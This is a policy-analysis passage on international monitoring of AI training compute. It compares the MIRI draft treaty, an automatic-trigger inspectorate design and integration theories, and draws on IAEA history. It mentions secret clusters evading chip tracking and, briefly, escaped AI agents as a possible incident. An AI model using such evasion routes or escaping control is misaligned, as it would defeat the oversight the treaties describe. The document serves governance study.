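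Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. France would report the plan to the technical body, with all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would go to the site and check the methods against the permitted list. Training could start only if both approved in writing. The French government would have no vote on their decision, on the threshold, or on amendments to the treaty, which take effect once the Council agrees. It could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

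An American company would need the same two approvals, so each superpower could stop the other's medium-sized training runs. Challenge inspections would give them much less power over each other, because these require the Council's consensus and either power could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft has other safeguards, including continuous monitoring of declared sites and a requirement that the technical body give Washington and Beijing everything it learns. These would be of limited use against secret sites, which challenge inspections are meant to address.

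Other states would face demanding inspection rules. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. It would have some protection, because both it and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the team.

If the Council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It might also be able to disable chips remotely, if engineers develop the necessary features. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act without the Council's permission. The draft calls these measures Protective Actions, and they include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China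 could block a finding against itself.

This makes leaving the treaty dangerous. A former member would lose access to members' chips and chip-making equipment. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a country left and trained a model with that much compute, the remaining members could see it as a legitimate target, even if it only wanted a good chatbot.

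Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate membership. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that a treaty is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve each change. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they describe a staged version that starts with transparency. Even that would go further than the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. Neither has a verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China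 Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### A permanent inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues began by comparing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In the most common arrangement, the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty can instead create its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW, or delegate the work to an existing organisation, as the NPT did with the IAEA.

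Inspectors from an institution appear in 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of the bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Two states can arrange to inspect each other, but a treaty with 100 members would have 4,950 pairs of states to arrange inspections between. A neutral staff avoids that problem, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political.

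The percentages are consistent with 61 bilateral mechanisms, three with institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 with institutional inspectors. Such inspectors are therefore much more common in multilateral mechanisms, though just over half of those lack them. The 99 mechanisms are also not all independent pieces of evidence, because negotiators who have funded an inspectorate will tend to give it several jobs, and each job may count as a separate mechanism.

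Bilateral and multilateral treaties also differ in ways besides the number of parties. The best-known bilateral ones were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar weapons to limit and large intelligence services to watch each other with. The data support the conclusion that states have often used institutions when they wanted inspections among many members. They don't show that institutional inspectors catch more cheats, or that governments would accept them for AI. If only two countries could train the most capable models, the bilateral treaties might be the better precedent for the inspections that matter most.

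Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in their database protecting national technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors) are in bilateral treaties, and that such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. But Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. This discrepancy needs checking, as the database may omit that treaty or classify the clause differently. Either way, the MIRI draft's promise not to interfere with other states' satellites has more precedent than Andersson Sundén and colleagues' findings suggest.

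Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore make sensors the first layer of their design. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud services, along with any measurements operators volunteer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare this network with the 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear tests. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when a state asked or the data looked unusual.

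Andersson Sundén and colleagues' most original proposal is to let an anomaly trigger a challenge inspection automatically. States have been unwilling to accuse a suspect with a powerful friend, and under an automatic rule they wouldn't have to. The rule would also give a good deal of power to whoever sets the alarm's sensitivity. If the network checked 1,000 sites every week and each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, there would be about 52 false alarms a year. If the network also caught one real violation that year, about 98% of the resulting inspections would be of innocent sites. A less sensitive alarm would cause fewer pointless inspections but miss more violations. The researchers leave this calibration for later work, but governments would surely want to settle it before they signed.

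### Which designs are supranational on paper?

The MIRI draft provides for supranational authority. Amendments would bind members outside the Council even if they had never accepted them, and the technical body could pause a company's training run over the objections of the company's government. But the United States and China would keep a veto over nearly everything the institution did, so for them it would be close to an ordinary intergovernmental bargain. Most other governments would give up a lot of control, much more of it to those two countries than to the international staff.

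The certification schemes are intergovernmental. If a state fails its assessment, the organisation refuses to certify it but does not issue a binding order. Other states then restrict trade under their own laws. A small exporting state might feel it had to comply, though the pressure would come from the risk of losing access to its trading partners' markets.

The Uppsala design is somewhere between the two. An automatic trigger would let the inspectorate begin an investigation without a vote by any government. The proposal includes no penalties, so the power to punish would presumably stay with states.

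The speed of AI development gives all these bodies a reason to acquire more authority. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules in force since 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. If a hundred parliaments had to ratify every technical revision, the rules would usually be out of date. One way to avoid this is the director-general's thirty-day power in the MIRI draft, which lets a single official change what companies around the world may do, at least briefly.

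### Who could contest a finding?

Participants in a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South used the Uppsala database to study how well inspected states can defend themselves. They coded 128 arms control agreements for access (authority to see and inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the amount of reporting and compliance required). Access and burden rose almost together, but recourse lagged behind both.

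The first result is partly true by definition, since when one state gains a right to inspect, another gains a duty to let the inspectors in. The lag in recourse is more informative, because negotiators could add an appeal when they add an inspection. However, a coding exercise can only show that a clause exists, not whether anybody uses it or which states it mostly affects.

In the coding, multilateral agreements also tend to have more consultation and weaker inspection powers. This is compatible with the finding that multilateral treaties more often use institutional inspectors, because a treaty may employ professional inspectors and still give them less power than the thirty Americans outside a Soviet factory had. A global compute body might therefore give most members consultation rights and a complaints procedure while a few governments decide what counts as compliance.

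Critics fear that this would repeat the inequality of the NPT. The treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states and put the main burden of inspections on everyone else, in return for a promise of disarmament that the five have not fulfilled. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory, built nuclear weapons and gained standing. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Critics conclude that an unequal AI regime would be unstable as well as unfair, because excluded states would learn that having the technology protects them better than following the rules.

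A common reply is that a country would gain less by leaving an AI treaty than by leaving the NPT, because no country can make itself safe from a dangerous AI system by building another one. This argument is persuasive for governments that worry mainly about losing control of AI, but a government that sees AI as a source of wealth and military strength could still expect to gain a lot by leaving.

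A better reply is that compute inspections would fall mostly on powerful countries, since the largest data centres are in the United States and China, and a country with few chips would have little to declare. Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals outside inspections. Even the MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT here, because its training limits and monitoring apply to both superpowers.

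The MIRI draft resembles the NPT much more closely in the advantages it would preserve. Between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025. People could keep using them, but nobody could train new ones of that size without a special exemption. Similarly, the NPT recognised only states that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Many of the AI models have openly released weights, so people in other countries can run them, which reduces the advantage of the countries that trained them. The restriction on chip-making equipment would be a more lasting problem. Even sales between members would require the Council's consensus, so a country without a chip industry might never get one.

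### Appeals, votes and published findings

Trager and colleagues try to limit the imbalance by including technical experts, civil society representatives and states without frontier AI on the board. They also want the organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology. Belfield's agency would likewise promote research and access. These benefits would give poorer states a reason to join, but wouldn't help a state that thought an inspector had made a mistake.

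An appeal helps only if somebody other than the accuser decides it. In the MIRI draft, a government that objected to a Protective Action would appeal to the Council, where the attacking government might have a veto. An independent panel would be fairer, but a large site could pass the draft's training limit within hours. If an appeal suspended a shutdown order, a guilty operator could finish the run before the hearing. The shutdown would have to come first, followed by a quick review and perhaps compensation for innocent operators.

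Voting rules matter as much as the number of seats. Suppose each Council member has an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting to a reasonable proposal. Under consensus, a Council of two would adopt 81% of such proposals and a Council of ten only 35%. With a simple majority, the Council of ten would adopt more than 99%. Scher and colleagues are right that a small Council acts faster under consensus, but a larger one could also act quickly if its members gave up their vetoes, though neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on its own security.

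A possible compromise is to deny a state a vote on findings about itself and require a large majority of the other members. This needs a Council of reasonable size, because with only two members, each would alone decide the findings about the other.

States also need evidence to contest a finding. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China everything the technical body collects, while the director-general decides whether to share detailed results of model tests with other members or the public. Publishing the findings with secrets removed would let outside experts look for errors and make it harder for a powerful government to suppress an awkward result. It would not guarantee action, however. If the body reported a breach to the UN Security Council, a permanent member could still veto action against an ally.

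### Recruiting and keeping inspectors

All these procedures require the body to employ people who understand what they inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives.

A small inspectorate could afford higher salaries. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP implies a wage bill of about $30 million a year at $130,000 each, or $116 million at $500,000. For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, he estimates about 2,300 inspectors, who would cost about $300 million or $1.15 billion a year at the same salaries. The body could pay most of them ordinary salaries, because checking serial numbers and seals doesn't require somebody who could design a frontier model,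 although judging whether a training transcript is genuine might.

Rotation would help prevent inspectors from becoming too close to the companies they visit or to one government, but it can also force out experienced staff. The OPCW limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI inspectorate should learn from the resulting loss of expertise. A body could rotate inspectors between countries without dismissing them, and keep strict term limits for its leaders. The MIRI draft limits the director-general to two four-year terms, although the Council could recall one who displeased it.

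Governments or companies could also lend engineers to the body and keep paying their salaries. This would close the pay gap cheaply, but inspectors who expect to return to their employer may hesitate to embarrass it. Most suitable engineers work for American and Chinese companies, so the body would borrow many of its experts from the firms it inspects.

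## Why might monitoring lead to wider integration, and why might it not?

Belfield's prediction that monitoring institutions will create pressure to close their own loopholes is a new version of an old argument. Since the 1940s, political scientists have disputed whether an organisation with a narrow technical job tends to acquire more jobs and more power over states. They developed most of their theories to explain Western Europe, so applying them to AI chips is a large extrapolation. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that research on global AI rules was still mainly descriptive or policy-oriented, with little theory.

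### Mitrany's technical agencies

David Mitrany set out functionalism in *A Working Peace System* (1943), which P. G. Bock summarises in his part of *International Integration*, a 1960s encyclopedia article by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues. Mitrany thought people increasingly wanted services, and that governments provided them badly because they divided the world by territory rather than by problem. He therefore wanted states to hand each job to an international agency designed for it. He expected agencies with overlapping work to start cooperating, and planning bodies to coordinate groups of them later. A general political authority might eventually emerge, though Mitrany left this step vague.

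A functionalist compute agency would consist of engineers who count chips. It would have only the authority it needed to count them, so it might have the right to read serial numbers but not to decide who may train a model. Mitrany expected technical experts to settle such limits without political argument, which critics consider naive and undemocratic. *International functionalism and democracy* argues that functionalism does not need this assumption, because its underlying claim is only that institutions work best when their form and authority fit their function.

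Inis Claude, another critic, denied that anyone could separate technical work from politics. He expected governments to put off cooperation on welfare until they had settled their political disputes. Bock sensibly answers that all technical work has political effects but can proceed separately as long as governments regard it as technical. A compute monitor might benefit from this at first, if governments saw its work as stocktaking. It would probably lose that benefit once its inspectors reported that a major power had more chips than allowed.

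### Haas and the three kinds of spillover

Neofunctionalism, the theory developed by the political scientist Ernst Haas, kept Mitrany's interest in technical tasks but paid more attention to the people who stood to gain from them. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) quote Haas's 1958 definition of integration, in which political actors are "persuaded to shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". This definition requires more than a transfer of tasks and authority, because companies, parties and officials must also start looking to the centre for solutions.

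Monitoring could lead to wider integration through spillover. States give a central institution a limited task, discover that it cannot complete the task with the powers it has, and grant it more. They needn't agree on where this is leading, since each may only want the full benefit of the original arrangement. Haas's main example was the European Coal and Steel Community, whose six members extended the approach to their wider economies within six years.

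Later scholars distinguished three kinds of spillover. *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration* (Heidebrecht, 2025) uses them to study the European Commission. Functional spillover happens when doing one task requires doing another. Inspectors who count chips in data centres can't tell how many are missing without sales records, so they would ask for those too. Political spillover happens when interest groups find national solutions inadequate and take their demands to the central institution. A cloud company facing inspections by twelve governments might lobby for a single international inspection that all twelve accepted. Cultivated spillover happens when the organisation's own officials bring about further integration. A director-general could propose a training course for national inspectors, broker a compromise over its funding and then run the course.

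Political spillover looks like the weakest of these for compute, because most companies would prefer no inspection. The most likely supporters are companies that already face strict rules at home and want foreign competitors to face them too.

In his part of *International Integration*, Haas warns that wider integration is not automatic. When governments discover that a small commitment has led to a large one, they may welcome the result, or they may decide that the original commitment was a mistake and retreat. Haas sees little reason to think they are less likely to retreat than to welcome it.

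Haas also thought that the tasks most likely to grow are specific and economically important, but impossible to complete without new powers. A common market in a few products fits this description, while uniform road signs are too trivial to change what anyone expects from the centre. Merely counting chips is more like standardising road signs. If the count determined who could buy chips, as in Belfield's scheme, it would be much closer to the common market.

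Membership is a bigger problem. Haas thought that organisations rarely worked well when their members differed widely in power, wealth and political institutions. He also thought that cooperation on defence and armaments spilled over less into other areas than common markets did. A monitor that included the United States, China and a hundred countries with few chips would have both disadvantages from the start.

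He did allow that a sudden sense of common danger could overcome such differences. NATO's chief architects had not intended its military integration, which grew out of the alliance's weakness during the Korean War. In the early 1960s, however, disagreement over the control of nuclear weapons began to divide the members. A serious AI accident might similarly strengthen a compute monitor, but its members might later divide over who should control the most powerful models.

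### A test on a global organisation

Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, asked whether the methods of the European institutions in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could also work at the United Nations. He returned to the question in a 1964 book about the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which employers and unions have votes alongside governments. In *Beyond the nation state*, an introduction to the reissued book, Ruggie and three colleagues (2008) describe Haas's finding that the ILO developed a meaningful body of labour law but could not rise above the politics of its members. Governments, unions and employers wanted different things, so they tended to agree only on neutral technical services.

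This is the most relevant of Haas's own tests, because the ILO is a global organisation. The result is discouraging, though it is only one case, and an unusual one. Wolfram Hanreider, in his part of the encyclopedia article, offers a more general explanation. Bodies such as the Universal Postal Union do technical, specialised work that has little influence on governments' main political concerns, which is why governments tolerate it and why it rarely spreads to more controversial subjects. The founders of a compute monitor would face the same trade-off, since a narrower task would make the monitor easier for states to accept but less likely to grow.

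### Scope and level can move apart

Haas predicted in the 1960s that the six Community members might form an economic and de facto political union for economic and social welfare by the end of the decade. Instead, France boycotted the Community's Council for about seven months in 1965 and 1966, and governments did not make major changes to the treaties until the Single European Act of the mid-1980s.

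Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, revised the theory to allow for such stalls in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970). He separated an organisation's scope, meaning the issues it covers, from its level, meaning its authority to decide them. Task expansion increases scope, but only a gain in authority increases level. In each crisis, governments can move either of them up or down. Stumpf, in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, sets out Schmitter's strategies, which would look roughly like this for a hypothetical compute monitor:

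| Strategy | Scope | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Up | Up | The body adds memory chips to its registry and gains the right to enter factories without consent |
| Spill-around | Up | Same | It starts to publish statistics and train national inspectors |
| Build-up | Same | Up | It still only counts chips, but no longer needs the host's permission |
| Retrench | Down | Up | It stops checking cloud customers, while members decide more of the remaining questions jointly |
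| Muddle-about | Up | Down | It debates every AI issue, but loses the power to order inspections |
| Spill-back | Down | Down | Members end site visits and keep a voluntary register |
| Encapsulation | Almost the same | Almost the same | Members respond to a scandal by setting up a working group |

According to Stumpf, Schmitter considered encapsulation the most likely response. Schmitter's revision makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because almost any outcome now matches one of the seven strategies. It is mainly useful here as a warning against treating growth as integration.

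### Why governments might stop it

Stanley Hoffmann, Haas's best-known opponent, thought governments would keep control of "high politics", such as defence and foreign policy, however much they integrated the "low politics" of economic and social coordination. In *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966), he describes the nation-state as "a factor of international non-integration", partly because states with different domestic conditions and world views pursue different foreign policies. Haas denied that anyone could draw a clear line between high and low politics.

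The same H100 can run a bank's chatbot or analyse intercepted messages for a spy agency, so nobody can tell from the hardware whether its use is commercial or a matter of national security. Haas was right that the line between economic matters and high politics is unclear, but a cautious government may respond by treating every large cluster as high politics.

Andrew Moravcsik's liberal intergovernmentalism, set out most fully in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), explains integration as the result of bargains between governments. Domestic groups, especially producers, shape what each government wants. The governments then negotiate, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. They give powers to an institution when they want to make their promises more credible. In this account, the institution's own officials have little independent influence. The theory would easily explain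 a founding treaty that gave the United States and China vetoes. Heidebrecht considers it well suited to major treaty decisions, but less able to explain institutional changes that no government initiated.

Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs are more specific about what governments protect. They define core state powers as the resources that come from a state's monopoly on legitimate force and taxation, including its army, police, border controls, public revenue and administration. Bora (2026), in *Isomorphic Spillover and Its Limits*, a study of EU defence industrial policy, argues that states are reluctant to share these powers because one country's gain is often another's loss. Integration then proceeds where states resist it least, through regulation rather than central administration. A compute monitor might therefore write technical standards for many years before it could send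 inspectors into secured sites. The theory is less pessimistic than Hoffmann's because it leaves room for common rules even in sensitive fields.

In 2009, Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks added public opinion to the explanation. Their theory, postfunctionalism, holds that European integration advanced easily while the public paid little attention, but became harder once parties and referendums made it a question of national identity. After that, an efficient arrangement could fail because people disliked being governed from elsewhere. Heidebrecht likewise counts low public attention among the conditions that favour spillover. The public could easily overlook a chip registry, but would notice an order from abroad to close a data centre. The theory applies less to China, where no opposition party can campaign against the monitor, although the government may still worry about appearing weak.

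### How an organisation gains freedom from its members

These four theories concentrate on what governments and voters will accept, but an organisation's staff can also have some freedom. Principal-agent theory treats states as employers (the principals) who hire an organisation (the agent) to do a job. The agent then learns more about the job than the states know. States can control it through budgets, reporting rules and dismissals, but close supervision is expensive and defeats part of the purpose of delegating.

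Ruggie and his co-authors object to versions of this theory in which member states strategically control everything an organisation does. Any change then counts as evidence that the members wanted it, so no observation could prove the theory wrong. They prefer Haas's later work, which identified features that help an organisation learn and expand beyond its original mission. These include an effective executive head, a budget that members do not fully control, professional staff hired on merit, and easy access to outside experts. It also helps if the members are not deeply divided.

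A compute monitor would probably have good access to outside experts, since its staff would deal constantly with chipmakers and researchers. Its members, however, would be badly divided. Its independence in funding and staffing would depend on the founding agreement. A council that approved the budget every year, for instance, could easily punish the staff for an unwelcome finding.

Control of information would matter at least as much. If only the staff saw the raw inspection data, governments would have to rely on the staff's judgement. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would see all the data, so the staff would have little advantage over them but a large one over other governments.

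### From counting chips to settling disputes

An international body created only to count chips could plausibly acquire wider powers. States might first agree on a common definition of a chip, then share customs data, align their export rules, and set up a forum for disputes.

Without a common definition of which chips to register, states' counts would conflict from the start. One state might register every chip with at least half an H100's performance, while another registered only chips at least as fast as an H100. If the first state exported 10,000 chips of 0.7 H100-equivalents each to the second, the exporter would record 10,000 chips and the importer would record none. Inspectors would then spend weeks investigating a discrepancy caused only by the different definitions.

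A shared definition would transfer authority to the monitoring body only if chips changed so quickly that governments let its staff revise the definition instead of renegotiating it themselves. Bock describes this kind of sequence, in which governments first decide individually on expert recommendations, then their representatives decide together, and finally the agency decides by itself. Moravcsik's theory predicts that the process would stop before the agency could decide alone. If a small revision would bring a manufacturer's best-selling chip under the rules, the manufacturer would lobby its government to keep a veto. States will probably agree on a definition anyway, because it requires them to give up little, but they could go no further for decades.

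The body could next compare one country's exports with another's imports. It would need customs records that list chips by serial number, both from the two countries and from any country the chips passed through. The lower the compute threshold, the more it would need these records. Suppose errors left 1% of a million exported H100s unmatched. If those 10,000 chips were instead in a hidden cluster, at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in nearly eight years.

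A monitoring body would have a strong case for better customs data if it enforced the lowest of these caps, but could tolerate the error if it enforced the highest. The strength of functional spillover therefore depends partly on the founders' political choice of cap. Spillover also requires that countries cannot solve the problem by exchanging records privately, because otherwise they would not need a central body.

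Hoffmann's theory predicts that integration would stop here because detailed records could reveal what armed forces and intelligence agencies buy. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs would add that border control is a core state power. Governments might compromise by sharing annual totals and withholding serial numbers, in which case the body would know that chips were missing but not which ones.

If governments did share detailed records, they would soon see chips reaching banned buyers through other countries. Country A might ban sales to a certain buyer while country B allowed them, so dealers could import chips from A into B and resell them to that buyer. Manufacturers in A would lose a customer who could still get their chips, and might ask the new body for common export rules. This political spillover would happen only if the manufacturers preferred strict rules for everyone to lax rules at home,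 and if B gave up a profitable trade.

The other members could persuade B through a bargain, without help from the body's officials. Suppose the trade earns B $2 billion a year, while B values the extra security from ending it at $0.5 billion and the other members value it at $3 billion. B would lose $1.5 billion by agreeing. If the others paid B $2 billion, B would gain $0.5 billion and they would gain $1 billion. Moravcsik's theory predicts such a deal, so aligned export rules alone would not be evidence for Haas's theory.

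Hoffmann's objection is much harder to overcome at this link. The United States aims its controls on advanced chips largely at China, and a body that includes both countries can hardly write an export rule that satisfies them both. The United States and its allies could align their rules more easily outside the global body. That would increase integration within one bloc but would probably make a worldwide monitor harder to achieve.

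If states did adopt common rules, they would argue about what the rules meant. A manufacturer might sell a board carrying eight processors, each too slow to count as a covered chip. One government would treat the board as eight exempt chips and another as a single powerful device. Diplomats could settle a few such cases a year, but hundreds would justify a permanent panel. The panel would gain authority only if its rulings bound the losing side. It would matter more if companies could bring cases, since governments often avoid suing each other for diplomatic reasons.

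Postfunctionalism predicts that integration will stop when a ruling attracts public attention. Few voters would care about circuit boards, but many would care if a foreign panel made their government sell chips to a rival. A party could then win votes by promising to ignore the panel.

If each of the four links had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole chain would have a 13% chance. Haas and his opponents disagree mainly about whether success at one link makes the next more likely. If companies and officials get used to working through the centre, the chances might rise from 60% at the first link to 70%, 80% and 90%, giving the whole chain about a 30% chance. If each link instead threatens something that governments guard more closely, the chances might fall from 90% to 60%, 30% and 20%, giving about 3%. These numbers are illustrative. The second pattern seems more realistic for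 a global compute monitor, because aligned export rules would require the United States and China to give up a major part of their rivalry.

### Five tests of integration

Five observable changes can show whether an organisation has moved towards supranational authority.

| Test | What would count | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The body does work that its founders did not give it | More of the same work, such as extra site visits |
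| Majority decisions | A state that votes against a decision must still obey it | Majority votes on recommendations |
| Direct powers over firms | The body can fine a company or give it binding orders | Requests to the company's government |
| Own revenue | The body has income that governments do not approve each year | Larger contributions from members |
| Judicial review | A court or independent panel can make binding rulings against members and against the body | Mediation that either side can ignore |

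The test for new tasks measures scope, and the other four measure level. Even a small charge could give a monitoring institution enough revenue of its own to make it much more independent. A levy of $5 on each of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have raised about $100 million, more than three times the annual wage bill for Shavit's 232 inspectors at $130,000 each.

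Passing a test does not prove that spillover was the cause. If the founding treaty already provided for majority voting, a bargain between governments is the better explanation. Evidence for spillover would have to show that the body's earlier work created the demand for new powers. If an inspectorate gained the power to fine companies after years of complaints about false declarations, that would be good evidence of spillover. If it gained the same power a month after an AI disaster, the disaster would be the simpler explanation. Even then, the institution might have made a difference. Heidebrecht argues that the effect of an outside crisis depends partly on what powers an organisation already has and how well its officials use them.

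## Have global inspection agencies grown beyond their mandates?

Three global agencies that monitor banned weapons do work their founders did not plan. The IAEA checks nuclear material, the OPCW checks chemicals, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a network that detects nuclear explosions. Each took on new tasks fairly easily. They gained new authority over states less often, and usually only with the consent of every state it applied to. The main exception came in 2018, when OPCW members voted to give its staff a new power despite opposition from 24 member states.

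| Change | Trigger | Who resisted | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards on whole countries, from 1970 | The NPT | West Germany, Japan and others, over commercial secrets; India stayed out | Authority over states that joined |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Little open resistance, but weapons accidents stayed outside the duty to report | Tasks |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Iraq's secret weapons programme | States wary of intrusive inspections, some of which still refuse it | Authority over states that accept it |
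| Nuclear security plan, 2002 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | States that consider security a national matter | Tasks |
| Tsunami data from the test-ban network, 2006 | The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 | Little | Tasks |
| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | A sarin attack near Damascus | Syria, until Russia and the United States agreed terms | Authority over one state |
| Naming those behind chemical attacks, 2018 | Russian vetoes that ended an earlier inquiry | Russia, Syria, Iran, China, India and others | Authority to make findings |

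### From single reactors to whole countries

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, mainly to reverse the nuclear arms race. The agency would draw down American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow. In *Looking back*, an essay for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer counts four main tasks in Eisenhower's plan, none of which was expected to begin soon when the agency started work in 1957. The IAEA later took on a different job without ever getting the one Eisenhower proposed, so it did not simply outgrow its original role.

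The IAEA's statute let it inspect projects it had helped to supply, and others if the states involved asked. Its board approved the first ad hoc arrangements in 1959, according to the agency. A country that bought a reactor or fuel typically accepted inspectors for that purchase because the seller insisted. The inspectors had no right to look at anything else in the country.

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states made "voluntary offer" agreements, which cover only the material and facilities they choose to submit, according to the US government's International Information Programs. A compute monitor under voluntary terms like these would be nearly useless, because the United States and China could leave out most of the world's large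 clusters.

This was probably the largest gain in authority in the IAEA's history, and it came from the superpowers rather than the agency's staff. The superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they wrote the inspections into a treaty. Moravcsik's theory of bargains between governments explains this better than spillover does. The earlier inspections still had some influence, because negotiators could give the new work to an agency that already had inspectors and methods.

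States then limited what they had agreed to. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets, so the model agreement restricted routine visits. In practice, inspectors essentially confined themselves to nuclear material at locations the state had declared, according to a history quoted in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014). The board could call for a "special inspection" with no limit on access if the state agreed or if the board judged the matter urgent and essential. The IAEA had strong formal powers that it hardly used for two decades.

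### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while its safeguards agreement was in force. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. The government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The UN Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty.

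IAEA officials divided the possible remedies into those they could apply under existing agreements and those they said required more legal authority. The first group included taking environmental samples at places inspectors were already allowed to enter. For the second group, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared activity.

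The line between the two groups was partly tactical. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) reports that both the secretariat and the member states preferred explicit new authority, to avoid a long and perhaps inconclusive argument about which measures the old agreements already allowed. Some of the board's decisions between 1991 and 1997 suggest that the IAEA might have had a legal case for going further without a protocol. Winning that argument would have gained it little, because it still needed governments to give its inspectors access.

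The Additional Protocol is the best evidence in the IAEA's record for functional spillover. Inspectors could not tell whether a declaration was complete by checking only what it listed, so their original task created a demand for new powers. The secretariat also designed many of the measures. But governments acted only after a scandal, and each could still refuse the protocol. More than 140 states have brought it into force, though Argentina and Brazil have not. Iran has not ratified it but applied it voluntarily from late 2003 to early 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with the major powers.

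The staff had more freedom to decide how to use the access they already had. In 2002 they presented the board with a plan for "integrated safeguards", which would let them inspect a country less often if they were confident it had no undeclared activities. If they had ruled out secret reprocessing, for example, they could visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times. The board merely "took note" of the plan and the staff went ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

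When officials later extended this approach to judging each country as a whole, Russia and several other members objected that the judgements might be political or rely on other governments' intelligence. The secretariat had to spend about two years explaining the approach, but kept it. A compute monitor's staff could gain influence in a similar way if they decided which data centres to visit every month and which to visit once a year. That influence would be useful, but it wouldn't get them into a site that a government had closed.

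### Accidents and nuclear security

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until radiation set off alarms in Sweden two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other organises emergency help. The agency passes on the warnings and coordinates the help, but it gained no right to inspect reactors for safety or to shut down a dangerous one. The nuclear-weapon states also kept accidents involving weapons out of the reporting requirement.

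Nuclear security followed the same pattern. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the board approved a plan to help states protect nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. IAEA staff train guards, review national arrangements and give advice, which governments can ignore. Members' voluntary contributions fund most of this work. In Schmitter's terms, both changes are spill-around, because the agency's tasks grew but its authority did not.

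After a serious AI incident, governments could adopt an agreement like the accident conventions, promising to warn each other about dangerous models or escaped agents. They might do so within months, and a compute monitor would be a natural place to send the warnings. Such an agreement would not be a sign that inspections will follow.

### The OPCW and the power to assign blame

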